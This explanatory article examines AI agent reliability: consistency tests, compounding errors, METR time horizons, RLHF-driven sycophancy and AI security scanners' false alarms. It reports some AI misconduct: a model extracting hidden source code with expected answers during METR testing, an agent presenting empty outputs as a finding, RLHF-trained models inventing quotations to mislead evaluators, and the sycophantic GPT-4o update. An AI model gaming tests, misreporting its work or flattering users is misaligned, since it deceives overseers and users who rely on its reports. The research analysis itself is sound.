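Models that answer 96% to 98% of the questions on Humanity's First Exam correctly in a single attempt still score lower when they must be right consistently. The exam has 136 groups of four questions, and each group contains an original and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models all scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, or about 86% on average, when they had to be right consistently across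 a whole group.

Faisal identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's models ranked first, which makes it less likely that the company designed the test to favor them.

These scores come from an exam built from known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all available by June 2026, had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Scores would be higher on an ordinary set of easy questions, and the share that a leading model occasionally gets wrong would be smaller than one in seven.

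Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, on questions such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. The result is therefore more relevant to firms whose agents read scanned forms and photographs than to those whose agents work with emails and databases.

### Whether more capable models will become reliable anyway

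Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that solves every task every time is consistent by definition, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. On this view, developers should keep improving accuracy, and reliability will improve as a result.

They accept the argument for perfect models but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that testers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. One may fail the same tasks every time, so a firm can learn to avoid them, while the other fails different tasks on each run. Thinkingbox gives GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 as an example.

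The more often a model repeats a task, the closer to perfect it has to be. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 96% chance of completing a task four times in a row, but only a 37% chance of completing it 100 times in a row. An accounts department may process 100 invoices in a morning. More capable models do eventually become reliable, but the last few percentage points of success rate matter far more to that department than they do on a leaderboard.

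Newer models are much more consistent on Thinkingbox, which Rabanser and colleagues' results gave no reason to expect. GPT-5.4 solved 128 of the tasks on every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol only 82, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the number rose from 70 to 241. "Persistent inconsistency" fairly described the models of early 2026, but it fits the best models less well now.

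For Anthropic's models, this progress looks like what the objection predicts, since Opus 5 also has about twice the pass@1 of Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models fit the prediction less well, because GPT-6 Astra has a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4. It failed every attempt on 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, but it also succeeded every time on more tasks, so it seems to have become more consistent. Training that narrows the range of approaches a model tries could have this effect, though the results do not establish the cause.

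GPT-6 Astra has a lower pass@1 score than GPT-5.4. A firm that wants to fully automate some of these tasks might still prefer GPT-6 Astra, because the firm could hand over 231 kinds of request instead of 128 and would have far fewer erratic ones to check.

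## How errors add up over long tasks

Errors add up within a single long task the same way they do over 100 invoices. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps succeed independently, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% accurate per step therefore completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to be about 99.99% accurate per step, or make one error in 10,000 steps.

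*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate on each step. The result is encouraging because this length grows increasingly fast as p approaches 1.

| Accuracy per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
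|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a benchmark of short questions, but it would let the model handle tasks ten times as long. Compounding errors can therefore explain why a model with excellent scores fails at long tasks, though they don't fit Valentine's experience very well. If they had been his main problem, small gains in accuracy should have improved his scanner a great deal.

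### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps, so researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The paper came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and has since updated the measurements.

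METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and finds the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

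A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The professionals start without background knowledge, like new hires, so an experienced employee might need less time for the same task.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. If errors compound at all, they should compound on tasks like debugging.

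### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's paper *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. It applies the compounding formula to minutes of human work instead of steps. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially as the task gets longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

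Under this model, the horizon at success rate s is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(s) / ln(0.5). An agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80% and about 9 minutes at 99%. A firm that could tolerate only one failure in 100 could give this agent only tasks of up to about 9 minutes, even though the agent completes half of its 10-hour tasks.

Ord also estimated that, with horizons then doubling about every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every four months, the lag is about two years.

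### Do the measured horizons fit?

The half-life model fitted reasonably well at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25, compared with the predicted 0.32. Newer results fit less well. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, while the half-life model would have predicted 4 hours 40 minutes at 80%.

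Part of this mismatch may come from the curve METR uses. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both changes in full to Opus 4.6 gives a 50% horizon of 9.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.1 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rises from 0.07 to 0.22, which is still below the prediction.

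In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandons the assumption of a constant hazard rate and accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. Its extra parameter, k, equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

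For the agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% success, this change matters most at high success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | About 30 seconds |

On tasks longer than 10 hours, the agent does better than the half-life model predicts. It would complete about 35% of 20-hour tasks, compared with 25% if its hazard rate were constant.

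The 30-second figure is too uncertain to plan around. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth the length that METR's does. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A firm that needs 99% success has to test the agent on the firm's own work.

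A falling hazard could mean that agents recover from some of their mistakes, or that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. On tasks of roughly its 50% horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks were equally hard and random slips caused all the failures, six attempts at each task would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

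Even within METR's tasks, the time a task takes a human is an uneven guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. By contrast, under a constant hazard, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones.

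The latest horizons are much longer but also less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model broke the rules. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

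By May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

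The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

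### Repeating and repairing mistakes

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may correct an earlier error, so that errors compound less than the formula predicts, or it may build on the error and make things worse.

Sinha and colleagues measured the second effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

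To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was flawless, so the length of the history caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, and this happened in larger models too. The researchers suggest this is because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a run of mistakes another mistake is more likely.

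Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem of errors leading to more errors. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four additions in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By late 2025, the best models could follow a simple procedure for a very long time.

Models can build on a mistake in other ways when doing office work, and reasoning does not prevent all of them. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, which produced empty answers. Its later steps were competent but relied on this error, and it wrote up the empty answers as a finding.

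A second agent can catch some of these errors. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on freelance projects were too optimistic about their own output and rarely examined it critically. Adding a second agent to critique the work improved the results and made it possible to get better work by spending more. Agents can therefore fix their errors, but they often need someone or something else to point them out, and the extra rounds cost money.

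### Longer tasks outside coding

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the professional had taken, and found that each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. If compounding errors caused most failures in paid work, agents should have done much worse on the longer projects. The Center concluded that time horizons do not suit this kind of work.

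The sample contains too few successes to rule out a gentle decline in success rate as projects get longer, but a decline as steep as the half-life model predicts would probably be visible. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. If 15.8% were its success rate at that length, the half-life model would predict about 40% on projects half as long and 2.5% on projects twice as long.

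The type of work a project requires seems to matter more than its length. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game fairly quickly, but current models cannot do either. They can, however, finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

A much larger study found a similar pattern in text-based work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from the MIT study that rated AI output from 1 to 9. People with experience of the job made more than 17,000 evaluations of models' answers to tasks from a US government database of occupations. The tasks would take a person anywhere from minutes to weeks.

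Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If a task had a 60% chance of producing usable work, one ten times as long had a 52% chance. If the longer task were ten independent copies of the shorter one, all of which had to succeed, the chance would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Larger models also had their greatest advantage on short tasks, whereas their advantage would grow with task length if errors compounded.

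Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may depend on how many steps rely on earlier ones. Parts of a long report may have little to do with one another, and a manager may accept the report despite a small mistake. A program that fails even one test is less likely to be accepted. The slope also varied between job families. In about a quarter of them, a tenfold increase in task length clearly lowered the success rate, by 6 to 23 percentage points. In the rest, the researchers could not detect an effect.

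The true curve may be somewhat steeper. Evaluators reported the durations themselves, and errors in such estimates tend to make a relationship look flatter. They may also have missed more mistakes in longer documents. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, although the newer ones improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

Time horizons are easy to misread when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, because a modest gain in success then lengthens the horizon greatly. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the 50% horizon (the task length at which models succeed half the time) jumped from three or four hours to a week, while success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to 65%. A manager would still have rejected about one answer in three on a typical half-day task.

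More recent figures from inside OpenAI also show failures on short tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents handle the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Under the half-life model, that rate implies an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. But comparisons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would lower success at every length.

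Agents' success at OpenAI also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Outside coding, then, an agent is more likely to fail because it lacks a particular skill, fact or judgement than because small slips accumulate. METR's November tests included some non-coding work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

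A firm therefore can't assume that an agent will handle a task just because it is short, or that splitting a long job into pieces will make the agent reliable. Splitting the job can still show which piece the agent can't do, so a person can take it over. Compounding remains a serious problem in work such as reconciling a year's accounts, where each balance depends on the one before and a single wrong entry carries through to the end.

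## Training models on what human raters prefer

Valentine blamed his scanner's false alarms on training that teaches models to sound smart. If he was right, a model could become much more capable and still be no easier to build into an automated system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method most likely to have this effect, because it rewards a model for outputs that people like.

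### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages. The company trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, scores the responses and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring responses more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human preferences.

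Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. They can't judge every response the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each response a score, r, and developers fit the scores to the raters' choices with this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If responses a and b have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. As the difference in scores grows, the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one approaches 100%.

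Developers then train the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different responses have moved from where they started. Without this penalty, the model would end up giving only the top-scoring response to each prompt, even if that response is nonsense that the reward model overrated. A smaller β lets the model move further to gain reward.

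At the optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of response a over response b by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Training can greatly amplify a mild preference among raters. Suppose a question has two likely answers, a polished wrong one and a plain correct one, and raters prefer the polished one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the polished answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or nearly 58. A model that started out giving the polished answer 10% of the time would then give it about 86% of the time. With β = 1, the share would rise only to 14%.

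Real training only approximates this optimum, because reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and developers combine several rewards. But the formulas help explain when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that light training increases sycophancy if responses that agree with a user's mistake have a higher average reward than responses that correct it.

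The average reward can favour corrections even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer agreement 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The average reward difference is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model agree slightly less often.

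The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never gives the wrong answer, even multiplying the odds of that answer by 58 makes little difference. A model that knows more is therefore less vulnerable to this problem, at least on questions it knows about.

The same arithmetic also gives RLHF large benefits. Raters can easily see whether a response has the requested format or answers the question, so training makes these qualities much more common. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that raters preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. An agent could not work without being able to follow instructions. Given the message about the Meridian deal, a model that had only learned to continue text might write another message like it instead of updating the customer database.

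RLHF is therefore most likely to help with qualities that raters can see and to do harm where they have to guess. For example, few people could tell from reading a page of code whether an attacker could exploit it.

### How a harmless habit breaks a scanner

Valentine's customers were security engineers at large companies who already knew of more problems than they could fix. They wanted alerts only about flaws in running software, preferably software that attackers could reach from the internet. Even when Valentine's prompt described these requirements, the models reported database queries as "dangerous" when no attacker could exploit them, usually adding that the problem was only "potential".

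In a chat, a programmer may want to hear about a problem that the code narrowly avoids. A rater comparing a review that lists three possible flaws with one that reports none might well prefer the list, because it looks more thorough.

The same habit can make a code scanner's real findings hard to find among false alarms. Suppose a scanner examines 10,000 places in a company's code, 100 of which contain a real flaw, and detects 90 of the flaws. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,900 harmless places, it produces 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 reports are real. An engineer who spends 20 minutes on each report will need 195 hours to review them all, including 165 hours on harmless code.

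| Flaws detected | False alarms on harmless code | Reports | Real flaws among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 585 | 90 (15%) |
| 99% | 5% | 594 | 99 (17%) |
| 90% | 0.5% | About 140 | 90 (65%) |

The engineer's week would change greatly with a new model that raised a tenth as many false alarms, but hardly at all with one that found almost every flaw. This could explain why Valentine saw so little benefit from models with better scores. In security contests, for example, solvers know there is a flaw to find, so the contests don't measure false alarms.

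The damage grows if the company also has a second model write a fix for every report. That model would make 495 unnecessary changes to working code, and some of them could introduce new flaws.

### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Researchers noticed early on that training on people's preferences can make a model agree too readily. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises two of the first studies. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants, then found in existing preference data that raters were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues point out that this held even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

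The clearest case in a commercial product was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

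The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

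That trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that training has made too eager to please will get good ratings when users are asked whether they are satisfied.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the main cause. The earlier version of GPT-4o had also gone through reinforcement learning but was more balanced, so the problem seems to come from how developers choose and weight rewards, not from every use of human feedback.

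Votes from users may be a riskier signal than the judgements of hired raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour responses that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, as with ChatGPT's feedback buttons. A hired rater who does not share the user's misconception has less reason to favour a response that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues did not test this idea, but it fits what happened to GPT-4o.

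Researchers tested whether publicly available reward models favour responses that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a message doubting the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the error scored higher on average.

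These scores also predicted how a model's behaviour would change. Shapira and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. When they generated more responses, the one they kept was more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the same model before that training.

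This is good evidence that the mechanism is real and that it affects a large minority of prompts. It is weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026, whose developers keep their reward models private and may already correct for the bias. A developer could correct for it by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the penalty needs to be, but the developer would still need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is often implicit.

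Valentine complained that the models tried to look clever, which is not quite sycophancy, either. Models that only told people what they wanted to hear would have told his overworked customers that their code was fine. His complaint is closer to another line of research, on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators hired through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge it. The students could run the program and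 write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made evaluators more likely to approve the model's outputs but hardly improved the outputs' correctness. Evaluators also accepted far more of the incorrect outputs.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
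|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at supporting wrong answers. One model invented quotations full of economic statistics, which persuaded the evaluator to agree with its answer. Their programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

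The experiment behind these results had serious faults, though the results are often taken as proof of Valentine's theory. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

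When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that could process them, accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after, the opposite of the original result.

Their criticism has limits too. They retrained a model for only one of the three set-ups, changed several things at once and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

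The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to commercial models, which usually receive the documents they are asked about. The original experiment is more of a warning about what can happen when neither the model nor its grader has the facts, and even that depends on the model. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling.

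The two studies suggest that preference training can teach accuracy when the reward model has enough information to detect it. They also give some support to Valentine's theory, since people who rated code reviews without access to the whole application would have lacked information they needed to judge accuracy, much as the faulty reward model did.

### Other causes of the same false alarms

None of these experiments measured false alarms in a security scanner. A direct test of Valentine's theory would give the same code and instructions to a model before and after preference training, then count the false alarms from each. Valentine did not run this test, and at least three other causes could have produced what he saw.

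One reason a model may call a security flaw "potential" is that it lacks context. A database query assembled from pieces of text is dangerous if an attacker can supply one of the pieces, but harmless if they all come from a fixed list in another file. A model that sees only the query can't determine which case applies, so "potential" is accurate. The code also may not show whether the software is running anywhere or can be reached from the internet.

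*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traces the causes of 5,896 false alarms from vulnerability detectors. In 14.6%, the detector did not follow the code far enough through other functions. In 63.3%, it misidentified the role of a particular point in the program. The remaining 22% or so includes cases where language models misread the code or did not follow their prompts. OpenAI's Codex, for example, flagged harmless code and reported issues that did not fit the definitions in its prompt.

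The behaviour that annoyed Valentine does occur in newer tools, but it seems to cause only a minority of false alarms. Most came from the tools not understanding the program well enough. Some of those misjudgements could still come from training that favours finding a problem, but that can't be determined by classifying the errors.

Poor prompting is another possible cause. Valentine's prompts described his customers' situation in full, so they did not leave out the requirement, but a different kind of instruction might have worked better. A developer working on the same problem told him that it helped to make the model prove a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it and naming the line of code that input would reach. A separate program then ran the input and checked whether execution reached that line. Another developer recommended telling models explicitly to give up under certain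 conditions.

These remedies show that a firm may be able to fix the problem without waiting for a developer to train a better model. They don't rule out preference training as a cause, because a prompt that allows the models to find nothing could counteract a tendency to find something even if that training produced it.

OpenAI offers a similar remedy. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, it says that most AI security tools "simply flag low-impact findings and false positives", and presents a product that studies the whole project and validates its findings automatically. OpenAI has an interest in criticising other tools, but its remedy does treat the problem as one of context and checking.

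The last possibility is that the models of 2025 were not good enough. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test that supports this explanation, run by Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, had found flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Semgrep gave the files containing two of these flaws to several other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and the models mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the exact function.

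In that test the models had the right file and a plain request to find flaws, so neither a bad prompt nor a habit of reporting too much explains why they missed the flaws. The test covers only two flaws, chosen because Mythos Preview had found them, so it probably exaggerates the difference between the models. But Valentine also wanted his scanner to find more real bugs, and changing the rewards won't make a model report a flaw it can't detect.

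### What AI bug-hunters found in 2026

The records of curl, a free program for transferring data, show how quickly AI security reports improved. Curl has more than 20 billion installations, and outsiders regularly report possible flaws to its developers. During 2025 and early 2026, people sent so many worthless AI-written reports that the project ended its cash rewards for reporting flaws on 1 February 2026.

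Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had practically stopped by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all written with the help of AI. About 15% to 16% described a genuine vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI reports surged. More of the rest described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from sending junk, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. But developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg of the same improvement.

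The 15% figure happens to match the hypothetical scanner's share of real findings. Since people had a similar success rate before they relied on AI, a high share of unconfirmed reports does not by itself indicate preference training. Human bug-hunters also report problems that turn out not to matter, especially if they hope for a reward.

The scanner made by Valentine's company, ZeroPath, was one of the three main AI tools that curl's developers used to examine their code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimates that these tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Willison reports in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* that when the researcher Joshua Rogers sent in a long list of problems found with AI tools, Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings".

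ZeroPath says its scanner now independently verifies every potential issue before reporting it, and that this greatly reduces false alarms. The company is describing its own product, but the fixes in curl are public. Better models became available during the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra check.

Mythos Preview did less well on curl than its reputation suggested. A scan of 178,000 lines of code in May produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team checked them for several hours and accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour the documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing.

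Curl was an unusually hard test because people and earlier AI tools had already removed most of the easy-to-find flaws. When real flaws are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the findings even if the scanner is just as accurate. The report also listed about 20 bugs that were not security flaws, with hardly any false alarms among them. But its use of the word "confirmed" is worrying, because Valentine's models had at least labeled their doubtful findings "potential", and he had warned that smarter models might make the problem harder to detect.

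A much larger sample is more favourable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Six independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these findings and judged that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

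Fewer than 10% of these reports were false alarms, compared with about 85% of the hypothetical scanner's. Anthropic checked only findings that the model rated as serious, so the false-alarm rate could be higher among the less serious ones. Still, an engineer could use a scanner this accurate, and Valentine could not have bought one in early 2025.

The model overrated the severity of 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, almost a third. One would expect this from a model trained to sound impressive, but also from one that doesn't know how people use the software, since severity depends heavily on that. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

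Results from the web browser Firefox suggest that the model itself made a large difference. Its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time. Opus 4.6 was already a clear improvement on its predecessors. In February, Schneier drew attention to a report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws without a custom harness or specialised prompts.

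A good harness can make up for some lack of ability. In May, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that found the two models comparable. It also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding.

### Was ability or training the bottleneck?

Limited ability was probably a bigger obstacle to finding software flaws than a trained habit of sounding smart. Newer models found many more real flaws, and Semgrep's test suggests that older models would have missed some of them even with every advantage. Most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview reported were real, whereas more capable models should have kept producing about as many false alarms as before if preference training had been the main problem.

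This conclusion would be wrong if developers had mainly changed how they reward models. They increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as finding a flaw and proving that it can be exploited. This training may have both improved models' abilities and weakened the bad habits they learned from human preferences. The public evidence does not rule this out, because developers rarely publish versions of a model that differ only in how they were rewarded.

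Although the false alarms have subsided, Stenberg complains that AI-written reports still use too many words, and that each one now runs to hundreds of lines with convoluted explanations. Preference training is a plausible cause, since people tend to approve of long answers, even flawed ones. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse answers. The extra length takes up the time of volunteers who have to read these reports, even if every flaw they describe is real.

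Such habits are also easier to correct in security, because a tool can often test whether a reported flaw can be exploited. No program can check a market analysis or a letter of tax advice by running it. Training for such analysis and advice will probably continue to rely more on human preferences, and raters who don't open the files behind a report may keep rewarding confident reports that are wrong.

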